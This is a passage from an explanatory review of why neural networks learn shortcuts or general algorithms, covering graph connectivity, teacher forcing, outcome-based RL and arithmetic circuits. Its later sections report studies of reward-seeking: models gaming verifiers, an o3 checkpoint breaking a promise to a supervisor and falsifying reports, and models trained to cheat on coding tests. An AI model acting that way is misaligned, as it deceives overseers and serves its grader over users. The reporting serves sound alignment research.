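Because the reach grows exponentially, seven layers are enough for a diameter of 1,000. This agrees with *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024), which proved that the depth needed for connectivity grows with the logarithm of the graph's size. But the factor of three depends on the setup. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026), transformers write out each step of a graph search, and each additional layer only doubles how far they can look ahead.

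A chain of ten nodes has a diameter of 9, and a clique has a diameter of 1. The two-layer models that failed on these graphs therefore had enough layers to solve them.

### Shared neighbors and degrees

To find out what the models had learned instead, Ye and colleagues split the weights into two parts. The names of the nodes carry no information, so a model has no reason to treat node 5 differently from node 12. If it treats all nodes alike, each square block of its attention weights has one value along the diagonal and another everywhere else. Such a block can be written as

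a × I + b × J,

where I has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and J consists entirely of ones. The researchers did not force their networks into this form, but networks with random starting weights converged to it approximately.

In the first layer, the I part scores a pair of nodes by the number of neighbors they share, counting each node as its own neighbor. This is the first step of matrix powering, and the researchers call this part the algorithmic channel. The J part, the heuristic channel, adds up the entries in each node's row and multiplies the two sums. Each sum is the node's degree (its number of edges) plus one, because each node counts itself, so the J part ignores which nodes the edges lead to.

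For two cliques of ten nodes each, the scores are:

| Pair | Shared neighbors | Product of degrees | Connected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same clique | 10 | 100 | Yes |
| Different cliques | 0 | 100 | No |

Degree counting gives all pairs the same score, so it cannot separate the cliques. It has a similar problem with two chains, where almost every node has two edges.

On random graphs it does much better, because nodes that are cut off from the rest usually have few edges, so a low degree is good evidence that a node is unconnected to most others. For example, in an eight-node graph where each possible edge is present with probability 0.2, about 21 percent of nodes have no edges at all.

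### Which graphs strengthen the heuristic

For each pair of nodes, let φ be the probability the model gives to their being connected, and let D be how much a stronger heuristic channel would raise their score. The slope of the loss with respect to the strength of that channel is proportional to the average over training graphs of

(sum of D over unconnected pairs) − (sum of D × (1 − φ)/φ over connected pairs).

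If this is positive, gradient descent weakens the heuristic. Every unconnected pair counts against it with a weight of 1. A connected pair counts in its favor with a weight that depends on how well the model already handles that pair:

| Probability given to a connected pair | Weight in favor of the heuristic |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 99 |

At the start of training, the model gives most connected pairs a low probability, so their weights are large and both channels grow. In a one-layer model, this phase lasted about 200 of 10,000 steps. By the end of it, the model classified the easy connected pairs correctly, and the rest of training depended on the training graphs.

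If a graph is within capacity, the algorithmic channel can raise φ close to 1 for all its connected pairs, so they stop supporting the heuristic. If the graph is also disconnected, its unconnected pairs still count against the heuristic. Training on within-capacity graphs therefore tends to remove the heuristic.

Connected graphs beyond capacity have the opposite effect. The algorithmic channel cannot find a path between their most distant nodes, so φ stays low for those pairs unless the heuristic raises it. These graphs also contain no unconnected pairs, so predicting that every pair is connected is always correct. If the heuristic raised all scores equally, one distant pair with φ = 0.01 would offset 99 unconnected pairs. This imbalance shrinks as the heuristic grows and φ rises, so the heuristic does not necessarily dominate completely.

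Ye and colleagues proved that, at the point where training settles, the heuristic channel must be zero if the penalty from unconnected pairs exceeds the reward from connected ones. If the two are equal, weight decay still removes the channel. This condition depends on the trained weights as well as the data, so the theorem does not give the share of overly large graphs at which a model starts to rely on degrees.

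The earlier comparison of losses suggested that a model with room for both could use the algorithm where it works and the heuristic elsewhere. In the connectivity task, this can still cause errors on easy problems. If every training graph has a diameter of at most 9, two nodes with no path between them within nine steps must be unconnected. If some graphs are larger, the nodes may just be far apart, and the model lowers its loss by guessing from their degrees. It then also guesses this way for nodes in two separate chains, where the lack of a path within nine steps would have given the right answer.

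### Filtering the training graphs

The theory suggests a simple remedy of removing training graphs that exceed the model's capacity. Ye and colleagues first tried this on random eight-node graphs with one-layer models, whose capacity is a diameter of 3. Models trained on all graphs learned a mixture of the two channels. When the researchers kept only graphs with a diameter of at most 3, the algorithmic channel's share of the squared weights rose to nearly 100 percent.

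A stricter filter, which limited training graphs to a diameter of at most 2, worked less well. The models solved short chains but failed on chains that required three steps. In their training data, two nodes were connected exactly when they shared a neighbor, counting each node as its own neighbor. This rule fit the data as well as the full algorithm did, so the models didn't need to learn the third step. A looser filter that allowed a diameter of 4 made the models rely on degrees again. Models did best when the training data included graphs up to their capacity and none beyond it.

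The filter does not have to remove every graph beyond the model's capacity. When the researchers mixed in a small share of these graphs, part of the heuristic channel remained, but the models still solved every two-chain test graph as long as the algorithmic channel had more than roughly 90 percent of the squared weights. A weak heuristic can slightly raise the scores of unconnected pairs without changing the final answers.

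The remedy also worked for the standard two-layer transformers that had failed at the beginning. The researchers trained new models with the same design, changing only the training graphs, which they limited to a diameter of 9 or less. The new models could solve separate chains of up to ten nodes and did better on two cliques.

Filtering has a drawback on the original random graphs. A model that relies only on matrix powering gives no score to connected nodes more than nine steps apart, while a model that used degree counting would often have predicted these connections correctly.

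### Simplifications in the theory

The proofs assume that no weight is negative, so scores can add up but never cancel. Negative weights could in principle let a network subtract the heuristic's contribution where it does harm. The trained networks could use negative weights, yet they had the same capacity limit and learned the same mixture, so this assumption probably matters little for the main result.

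Even the standard transformers differed from language models in ways that could matter more. They had one attention head per layer and used a ReLU in place of softmax, the usual function for turning attention scores into proportions. Each token also contained a node's complete row of the adjacency matrix. A language model that receives a graph as a list of edges must first assemble those rows, which may use some of its layers. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2025) reports that small transformers can learn graph search with the right training distribution. This result supports the general claim about data but not this particular limit.

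Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, found a related effect in a different design. A looped transformer applies the same layer repeatedly, so its user can add loops after training. As before, each loop triples the reach. The output is a mixture of information about the graph and a uniform matrix that links every node equally to every other, which amounts to guessing that everything is connected. Training with K loops makes the share of graph information after those loops equal to

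κ / (κ + δ),

where κ is the average number of separate parts in a training graph beyond the first, and δ is the error that remains after 3ᴷ steps through the graph. Disconnected graphs increase κ and protect the graph information. Structure that the model cannot resolve in K loops increases δ and moves the model toward the uniform guess.

A small bias of this kind grows quickly when the user adds loops. If training uses three loops and δ is a tenth of κ, the share of graph information is 91 percent after three loops, 41 percent after five and 7 percent after six. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with three loops on chains of four nodes solved chains of 16 nodes with six loops. It missed connections when run with too few loops and predicted false ones when run with too many.

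Their theory also allows for a few harder graphs in training. If these occur with probability ε, the number of extra loops the proof guarantees to be safe can grow at most in proportion to ln(1/ε), so reducing ε from 1 percent to 0.01 percent doubles the limit. The proof assumes a simplified attention layer and unlimited training data, and the researchers leave open whether other tasks behave the same way.

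Giving the model more capacity could be an alternative to filtering, but Yang and colleagues' results show that training may fail to use the extra capacity. From one starting point, models with up to four training loops reached the best solution, while those with six or eight stayed close to their initial loss. A starting point that preserved more graph information solved this problem.

### When nobody knows the capacity

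We can compute a graph's diameter and compare it with 3ᴸ, but for most tasks we cannot measure an example's difficulty or the model's capacity so exactly. There is still evidence that language models have comparable limits. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, concludes that a model's depth strictly limits how many reasoning steps it can take without writing them out. A chain of thought changes that limit, so a problem that is beyond a model's capacity when it has to answer immediately may be within its capacity when it can write out its reasoning first.

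Experiments can sometimes find the path length at which a model starts to fail. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a transformer with repeated layers that learned to find paths of one to five steps. It was perfect on paths of up to eight steps, but its accuracy collapsed at ten. This result shows the limit of one trained model, not necessarily its capacity. Capacity is what a model could do with the best possible weights, so a trained model may fail on a problem within its capacity.

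*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects problems of intermediate difficulty based on what the model can currently do. This filter is practical because it needs no theory of capacity and can change as the model improves. However, it could remove problems that the model cannot yet solve but could learn to, including those at the limit of its capacity that Ye and colleagues found necessary.

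Another approach is to keep the hard examples but make the heuristic useless on them. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), each problem contains a random tree and an exact copy of it with different node names. The model has to choose which of two nodes can be reached from a given starting node. One is in the same tree as the starting node, and the other is the corresponding node in the copy. The two have the same degree and depth, so counting their edges gives the right answer only half the time. Training on examples with distant nodes therefore cannot reinforce edge counting, whatever the model's capacity. But, as with the measures of variety, designing such examples requires knowing the shortcut in advance.

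### Training data that are too easy

Training only on small examples can also leave a heuristic in place. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, 2026) trained networks on breadth-first search, which starts at one node, marks its neighbors, then marks their neighbors, and so on. These were recurrent graph networks, which apply the same update at every step, and they were trained on 6,000 graphs of at most 16 nodes. The training loss measured errors in the set of marked nodes after each step, so the networks could not score well just by getting the final answer right.

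They then tested 23 networks on chains of up to 64 cliques of 16 nodes each. Six failed; after some correct steps, they marked nodes that the search had not yet reached. All six had reproduced every step on every training graph. The cause was again node degree, which each network received as an extra input although breadth-first search does not need it. Values near the top of the training range triggered the error. When the researchers fixed this input at a typical value, the same weights gave the right results.

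Adding 200 dense graphs to the training set also removed every failure. Dense graphs tend to have short paths, so these examples probably required no more steps, but they added a wider range of node degrees. Depth alone was not the problem, since all 23 networks solved mazes with paths of about 400 steps. A training set can therefore stay within a model's capacity and still fail to rule out a heuristic.

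### Harder data and worse methods

In the connectivity experiments, removing part of the original distribution produced a more general method, contrary to the common assumption that the best training data resemble the problems the model will face. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves a more abstract version of this result. Some classes of functions can be learned efficiently from a training distribution that differs from the test distribution but not from one that matches it, even with the best learning method for each case.

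Such results can also have causes other than capacity. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) found that mixing sequences of different lengths can help models learn sequential tasks that are otherwise hard to learn. The short examples make the algorithm easier to find. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that reinforcement learning on a graph task becomes intractable without simple examples. Both results support including easy problems, but neither shows that a model learns a worse method when the training data also includes hard ones.

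Hard problems alone are also not enough to produce a shortcut. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, asked language models to find a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones. Some models trained with reinforcement learning listed the eastbound trains instead of stating a rule. Across all models, this happened 40 times on the ten easier puzzle levels and 458 times on the ten harder ones. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained two copies of a model with different automatic checkers. The copy whose checker accepted lists used them increasingly often. The other copy did not, because its checker also renamed the trains, which makes a list useless. This checker penalized the shortcut directly, much as disconnected graphs did in the connectivity task.

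Evidence from language models does not support removing hard data as a general rule. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2026) ranked the examples in six datasets by how well thousands of models had performed on them. Training on only easy or only hard examples did not consistently improve performance across all levels of difficulty. This does not directly test the capacity explanation, because the model being trained may have the capacity to solve examples that most models get wrong. A more direct test would train models of different sizes on the same examples. If the explanation is right, removing examples that only the larger model has the capacity to solve should help the smaller model learn the algorithm and hinder the larger one.

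## Next-token prediction and reward for correct answers

Training can compare a model's output with the right answer token by token, or it can score only the final answer. Two path-following tasks show how much this choice can matter. In both, the model receives a shuffled list of arrows between nodes, and the simplest useful rule is to find the arrow that starts at the current node and write down the node it points to. In the first task, used to study next-token prediction, this rule is a shortcut that keeps the model from learning the rest of the task. In the second, used to study reward for correct answers, the same rule is the general algorithm.

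### Teacher forcing

When a language model writes an answer, each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next one. In training with teacher forcing, the model instead receives the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. When training on the answer "8, 1, 6", the model predicts 8 from the problem alone, 1 from the problem and the 8, and 6 from the problem, the 8 and the 1.

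Critics of next-token prediction often argue that small errors add up. If each token independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer contains at least one error about 87 percent of the time. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) points out that this argument assumes the model has learned to predict each token well when the earlier tokens are correct. The paper introduces a task in which teacher forcing prevents the model from learning to do so.

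In their task, several separate paths lead away from a start node. The model receives all the arrows in random order, the start node, and a goal at the end of one path. It has to write the path from the start to the goal. Suppose the start is 7, the goal is 6, and the arrows are

9→4, 7→8, 1→6, 3→9, 7→3, 8→1.

The two paths are 7, 3, 9, 4 and 7, 8, 1, 6, so after the 7 the model should write 8, 1, 6. An easy general algorithm is to start at the goal, follow the arrows backward to the start, and write the nodes in reverse order. This works because only one arrow leads to each node.

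Teacher forcing makes most of this work unnecessary, because the model can copy from the list of arrows:

| Token to predict | Correct path so far | Result of copying |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 8 or 3 |
| 1 | 7, 8 | 1 |
| 6 | 7, 8, 1 | 6 |

Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary movements. Copying fails only on the first step, where two arrows leave node 7. A model that splits its probability evenly there has a loss of 0.69 on that token and zero on the others, or 0.23 on average. It predicts 83 percent of tokens correctly but only half of all paths. With five paths of ten nodes each after the start, the average loss falls to 0.16 and the model predicts 92 percent of tokens correctly, but it finds the correct path only one time in five.

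This also happened in experiments. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) recounts that Bachmann and Nagarajan tested a pretrained GPT-2, a smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. None chose the right path more often than chance, even with only two short paths. The test problems came from the same source as the training problems, so this failure can occur without a distribution shift.

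### Why the first step is hard to learn

The general algorithm has a lower loss than copying, and it may be within the model's capacity, since other training objectives can produce models that solve the task. As with parity, the difficulty is in learning it. Once the model has learned to copy, the only remaining loss is on the first step. Finding that node 1 comes before node 6 doesn't reduce this loss, because the model still can't determine whether to go to 8 or 3. It has to trace the whole path back before its prediction improves, so gradient descent has very little signal to follow. The model can still lower its training loss by memorizing the first step of each training path, but this doesn't help with new graphs.

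Without the hints, the later tokens would provide that signal. In teacherless training, the model sees placeholders instead of the correct earlier nodes and has to predict the whole path from the problem. It can predict the node just before the goal by following one arrow backward, the node before that by following two, and so on. Learning each additional backward step lowers the loss, much as learning each stage of column addition does. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that teacherless training solved the task in some settings, although *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* notes that it did not work consistently.

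They also tried reversing the answers, so that the model writes the path from the goal to the start. Exactly one arrow leads to each node, so copying backward along the arrows gives the right answer at every step. Reversing the order thus turns the shortcut into the general algorithm without changing the graphs or the loss function.

### Predicting further ahead

In multi-token prediction, the model predicts several upcoming tokens at each position instead of only the next one. At the start node, it must also predict later nodes on the path without having seen the correct first step. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that multi-token prediction succeeds on graphs where next-token prediction fails.

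Multi-token prediction doesn't always succeed. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) compared six training objectives on graphs with three or five paths. With five paths of length five, two versions of multi-token prediction failed even when they predicted four tokens at once. The only model with perfect test accuracy had learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens rather than the token in each position.

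Training a model to predict further ahead can also make it worse at predicting the next token. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that this happened consistently in models trained on stories with extra token-prediction objectives.

Another option is to keep next-token prediction and change the training text. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes inserting information about what comes later, such as a later node in the path, before the path itself. On graphs with two paths of length ten, one variant could complete the task after generating its own subgoals. Predicting a subgoal near the goal takes fewer backward steps than predicting the first node, so it is probably easier to learn.

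The path task is an extreme case, because it contains a single hard decision and the rest can be done by copying. The effect is smaller in Blocksworld, a classic planning problem about rearranging stacks of blocks, where the objective changed accuracy by a few percentage points but didn't determine whether the model learned the task at all. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025), accuracy with next-token prediction ranged from 46 to 78 percent, depending on the size of the training set. The most accurate two-token variant reached 53 to 86 percent. That variant also had extra layers, but a version with only one extra layer still improved on next-token prediction at every training set size.

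*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) explains why researchers still take the path task seriously. If standard models with standard training fail on such a simple planning problem, next-token prediction may not be enough for harder ones. Bachmann and Nagarajan raise the same concern about story writing, where an early sentence can depend on the ending. But a task that is simple to describe can be unusually hard for gradient descent, and a model can rarely predict every later step of real text by copying. The experiments show that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning to plan, but not how often this happens in ordinary language.

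### Reward for the final answer

In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model writes whatever steps it likes, and only its final answer determines the reward.

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues studied this in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*. Each problem contains two separate chains of n nodes and names a starting node in one of them. The model must find that chain's last node. It writes nodes one at a time until it writes the last node of either chain, and gets a reward of 1 if that node is correct and 0 otherwise.

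They first proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot answer immediately for chains of every length. The proof assumes limited numerical precision and a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. The result is consistent with the capacity limit in the graph-connectivity task. A single layer is enough if the model can write intermediate nodes, because it can then follow one arrow at a time to the end of the chain.

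However, the reward does not require an efficient route. The researchers also constructed a model that usually steps backward, occasionally steps forward, and almost never switches chains. It takes many steps but still reaches the right end. Suppose that, on a chain of ten nodes, a model always moves forward from the first node and elsewhere steps backward three times out of four. It needs an average of 29,505 steps to reach the last node, while a model that takes the direct route needs nine. If neither model switches chains, both receive the full reward.

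Training favors the direct route because, at first, the model sometimes jumps to the other chain. Suppose each step has a 1 percent chance of a jump, after which either end is equally likely. An output of nine steps then ends correctly 96 percent of the time, but an output of 100 steps only 68 percent of the time. As long as jumps occur, extra steps lower the expected reward, even though the reward does not penalize length.

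### Why easy problems matter

Ran-Milo and colleagues describe the training data by its simplicity mass, the probability that the starting node is within a given number of steps of the end. For instance, if 10 percent of problems start at most three steps from the end, the simplicity mass at distance three is 0.1.

To see why it matters, suppose a model always moves forward except for a 20 percent chance of a jump at each step, after which either end is equally likely. Now reduce that chance to 19 percent:

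| Steps to the end | Correct at 20% | Correct at 19% | Gain in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.0% | 82.8% | 0.008 |
| 10 | 55.4% | 56.1% | 0.007 |
| 30 | 50.06% | 50.09% | 0.0003 |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | less than a billionth |

On long problems, the model almost always jumps at some point, so its final answer is practically a coin toss. A small improvement in each step hardly changes the reward, so training has almost nothing to reinforce. On short problems, the same improvement noticeably increases the reward. Because the rule for moving forward is the same everywhere on the chain, learning it on short problems also helps on long ones.

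The researchers proved both halves of this argument. If a fixed share c of the problems starts within a constant distance of the end, the model learns to step forward with a probability of at least 1 − ε, in a training time that grows at most in proportion to

n² / (c × ε²).

The model then steps forward on problems of any difficulty, including ones harder than those in training. Halving the share of easy problems at most doubles this bound. But if every training problem requires at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length, the model's behavior barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with n.

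The first proof also requires the training set to contain no problems of intermediate difficulty. The researchers think this condition comes from their method of proof, because training worked without it in their experiments.

### Experiments with Qwen models

Ran-Milo and colleagues then tested the idea on language models. Each problem was a set of equations that defined variables in terms of one another, and the model had to find the value of one variable. A problem's complexity measures how much reasoning this takes. The reward depended on the final answer and on using the required format.

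They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model, and tested it on problems of complexity 15. They also trained a Qwen-style model that had already learned from worked solutions to simpler problems of the same kind, and tested it on problems of complexity 20.

| Starting model | Complexity of training problems | Correct on the hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15 only | 52.9% |
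| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1 to 10 | 91.6% |
| Trained on simpler problems | 20 only | 43.2% |
| Trained on simpler problems | 1 to 20 | 84.8% |
| Trained on simpler problems | 1 to 17 | 78.7% |

Models that never saw problems at the test difficulty did much better than models that trained only on them. The mixed training sets were also more varied, and variety alone could have helped. A further comparison therefore held constant the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest problems and the amount of training. Easy problems still raised accuracy considerably. But training only on very easy problems did not work, so the model also needs some harder ones.

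In a version where the relevant variables formed a single chain, the researchers used a language model to examine 100 correct solutions by the trained Qwen model. It found that 98 of them traced the chain backward from the requested variable and then calculated the values in forward order. The models in the path task never learned this kind of backward search. The Qwen model could write out the search before answering, whereas teacher forcing on finished paths trains a model to begin the answer at once.

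This difference probably matters more than whether training uses a reward. If a model in the path task had to begin with the first node of the path, reward would not make that decision easier, because the model would still have to do the whole backward search before writing anything. Next-token prediction on written-out chains would teach the right procedure in the two-chain task, since copying along the arrows is the general algorithm there. The two sets of experiments used different tasks, so they cannot show that either objective is generally better.

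### What the model can do at the start

The proofs about the two-chain task cover a very simple model with one layer of linear attention, which omits the usual step that turns scores into proportions. Training changes only the attention weights and uses exact average gradients instead of estimates from samples. In experiments, the main results held without several of these simplifications, including when all the weights were trained on random samples. The Qwen results suggest that easy problems also have this effect in larger models, but the proofs do not cover those models.

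The more important assumption is that the model is already more likely to step forward than backward before reinforcement learning begins. The proof therefore shows that reward can turn a weak tendency into a reliable algorithm, but not that it can produce the algorithm in a model without that tendency.

A simple model of reinforcement learning shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the model chooses between strategies, using strategy i with probability pᵢ and receiving an average reward of rᵢ from it. With r̄ as the average reward over all strategies, the expected push toward strategy i is proportional to

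pᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄).

If a strategy always earns 1 and the alternative earns 0.5, the push is 0.125 when the model uses the better strategy half the time but only 0.005 when it uses it 1 percent of the time. A strategy the model never tries gets no push. Geodesic, a research group, uses a toy model to illustrate these "rich-get-richer" dynamics and how they depend on what the model learned in earlier training. Training on reward can therefore favor a worse strategy over the best one if the model already uses the worse one often.

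### Heuristics, then something more general

An agent trained on reward can first learn a heuristic and later replace it. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent that had to find cheese in a grid. In about a third of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The agent first moved up and left at random. It then learned to go straight toward the corner, passing through the cheese if possible, and finally to go directly to the cheese. At each stage its behavior became more complex and its reward came closer to the maximum.

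The last stage was worthwhile because some episodes had the cheese elsewhere. In an earlier experiment, a game always placed a coin at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Varying the coin's position would make that shortcut fail.

Such training may produce reward-seeking in language models, meaning that a model represents its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) and adapts its behavior to what it predicts the grader will reward. Reward-seeking is harder to remove by varying the problems because, unlike running right, it can work in every environment with a grader. Narrower tricks for getting reward work in fewer environments. For example, marking difficult software tests to be skipped works only where the model can edit the tests.

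### Measuring reward-seeking

A model that does what its developers want and one that does what its grader rewards behave identically whenever the developers and the grader agree. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what a model had learned about its grader.

They began with harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in computer code. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents according to which the grader rewards single quotes and users prefer double quotes. Another copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is

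(rate of single quotes when the grader rewards them) − (rate of single quotes when users prefer them).

A positive result means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The documents described only preferences, never how AI models behave, so the model could not simply imitate a described behavior. The grader and the users also needed opposite preferences. In earlier trials with only one stated preference, models inferred that everyone else shared it, so a model that followed the grader could have been trying to please the user.

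To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the developer's leadership. The method identified the right target in most tests, except that the model trained to please users still slightly favored the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original model already did too.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader increased during the run, whether the grader was in conflict with users, the developer's leadership or an invented EU law. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. The model's choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little.

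The largest effects came from a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards completing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents did not make it much less honest. Their main effect was to make it honest when they described a grader that rewards honesty, even though they also described leadership as wanting the task completed. A second test, about falsifying reports, had similar results.

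*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) gives an example from a late checkpoint. A user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the input described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate o3's increase in reward-seeking on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check therefore does not always measurably increase reward-seeking. The o3 and Olmo runs differ in too many ways for the comparison to show what causes the increase.

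### How variety could favor the grader

A trait can become more common without being the thing that training rewards, as *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be 1 for outputs with the trait and 0 for those without it, and let ω be the factor by which an update changes an output's probability. If each output's traits stay fixed, then

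change in the trait's frequency = covariance of ω and s.

For example, suppose a model reasons about its grader in 20 percent of its outputs. These outputs are correct 75 percent of the time and the others 50 percent of the time, so average accuracy is 55 percent. If an update changes each output's probability in proportion to its reward, the share that reasons about the grader rises to 0.2 × 0.75 / 0.55, or about 27 percent. The share rises even though the reward depends only on correctness, because this reasoning is more common among the correct outputs.

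Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

One possible reason is the same as for the induction head in the copying task with varied gaps. Suppose training consists of a million attempts, split evenly across environments. With ten environments, the model has 100,000 attempts in which to practice a skill that works in only one of them. With 10,000 environments, it has 100. A strategy that works everywhere can benefit from all million attempts either way. Variety weakens narrow skills relative to the general strategy, whether or not anyone intended the model to learn that strategy.

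*Physics of RL* bases its hypothesis on a toy model in which more varied training can compensate for a lower initial probability of reward-seeking. The boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each time the initial probability falls by a given factor, variety must increase by a roughly constant factor to compensate.

These arguments also apply to doing what the user asked, which is another strategy that works across environments. If the grader always rewards what developers intend, both strategies get the same reward, and which one is learned depends on the starting point and the learner's inductive bias. If the grader sometimes makes mistakes, reward-seeking has an advantage. Suppose the intended behavior gets 98 percent of the reward that a perfect reward-seeker does. If each update scales each strategy's probability in proportion to its reward,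 the odds in favor of reward-seeking become 7.5 times higher after 100 updates.

The o3 results fit this account but do not test the hypothesis about variety, because the researchers followed one run over time instead of comparing runs with different numbers of environments. There is better evidence that training a model to exploit its grader also affects its behavior beyond the original exploit. Højmark and colleagues measured two open-weight models that Redwood Research, a safety research organization, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. The tendency to side with the grader on a neutral question of coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

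Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward is only one of several similar goals that training could favor in this way, and that the others are about as plausible. Højmark and colleagues' definition is also broad, covering both models that seek approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding changes to their weights. The two kinds could behave very differently once the grader can no longer influence them.

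Developers can penalize an ordinary shortcut by training on inputs where it fails, such as copying sequences with unequal gaps. No such inputs exist for a reward-seeker that predicts its grader correctly, because the grader determines the reward on every input. Training can penalize a reward-seeker only when it mispredicts what the grader rewards, and the correction may just make it better at predicting the grader.

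## What large language models have been found to use

With small networks, researchers could control the training data and list the competing solutions in advance. They can do neither with a language model trained on a large part of the internet, so they have to work backward from the finished weights. They have made the most progress on how these models add small numbers.

### Arithmetic neurons in open models

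Nikankin and colleagues examined four open models with 6 to 70 billion weights: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Each problem combined two whole numbers with one of the four basic operations. Every number, including the answer, was a single token, so the model had to produce the whole answer in one pass through its layers. The researchers looked for the circuit using only problems the model answered correctly.

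The researchers located the circuit by replacing the activity of one component at a time, as in the earlier example of 226 − 68. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copied the two numbers and the operation to the position of the equals sign. MLPs in the second half of the network then produced the answer there. When they replaced everything outside this circuit with average activity, the model kept 96 percent of its score for how strongly it favored the right answer.

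They then looked at neurons, the individual units inside an MLP. About 200 per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough for the circuit to work. Most of these responded to a recognizable pattern:

| Type of neuron | Example of a pattern that activates it |
|---|---|
| Range | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The first number is even |
| Digits | A number has 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
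| Equal numbers | Both numbers are the same |
| Several results (division only) | The result is 4, 5 or 7 |

Some neurons directly raise the scores of answers that fit their pattern. For 226 − 68, the range neuron slightly raises the score of 158. Others respond to only one of the two numbers and pass information to later neurons.

An automatic procedure assigned 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type. Its criterion was fairly loose, because a neuron qualified if 60 percent of the problems that activated it most strongly fit that type's pattern.

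Removing all neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems that fit that type by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent. Accuracy on other problems fell less. One would expect a partial drop if several rules support each answer. When the researchers instead removed neurons from all the types that fit a particular problem, accuracy fell much further. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought it close to zero.

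Llama3-8B's mistakes came from weak heuristics rather than missing ones. The problems it got wrong matched more heuristic neurons on average than those it got right, but the neurons' combined contribution to the correct answer was slightly weaker.

Pythia's developers published saved versions from its training run, so Nikankin and colleagues could follow how the heuristics developed. The final model's heuristic neurons appeared gradually between step 23,000, the earliest version that was good at arithmetic, and step 143,000. At each stage, those already present accounted for an average of 79 percent of the heuristics' contribution. The researchers found no earlier mechanism that the heuristics replaced, and no sudden switch like the one in grokking. Their analysis does not cover the first 23,000 steps.

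### Numbers on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They argue that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add numbers using a trigonometric procedure similar to the one that small networks learn for modular addition.

In their account, a model represents a number as a position on a line and on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, for example, 7, 17 and 27 share a position. Attention moves the representations of both numbers to the end of the problem, the middle layers combine them into a representation of the sum, and later layers convert that representation into the answer token.

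To test the representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's real activity for the first number with the closest match that the line and circles could produce. The replacement had 86 percent of the real activity's effect on the right answer's score for addition, but only 66 percent for multiplication by 1.5, so the model probably also represents numbers in other ways.

They could not isolate the step that combines two numbers into their sum. They also acknowledge that the procedure may be one of several running in parallel, since the representation of the sum had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

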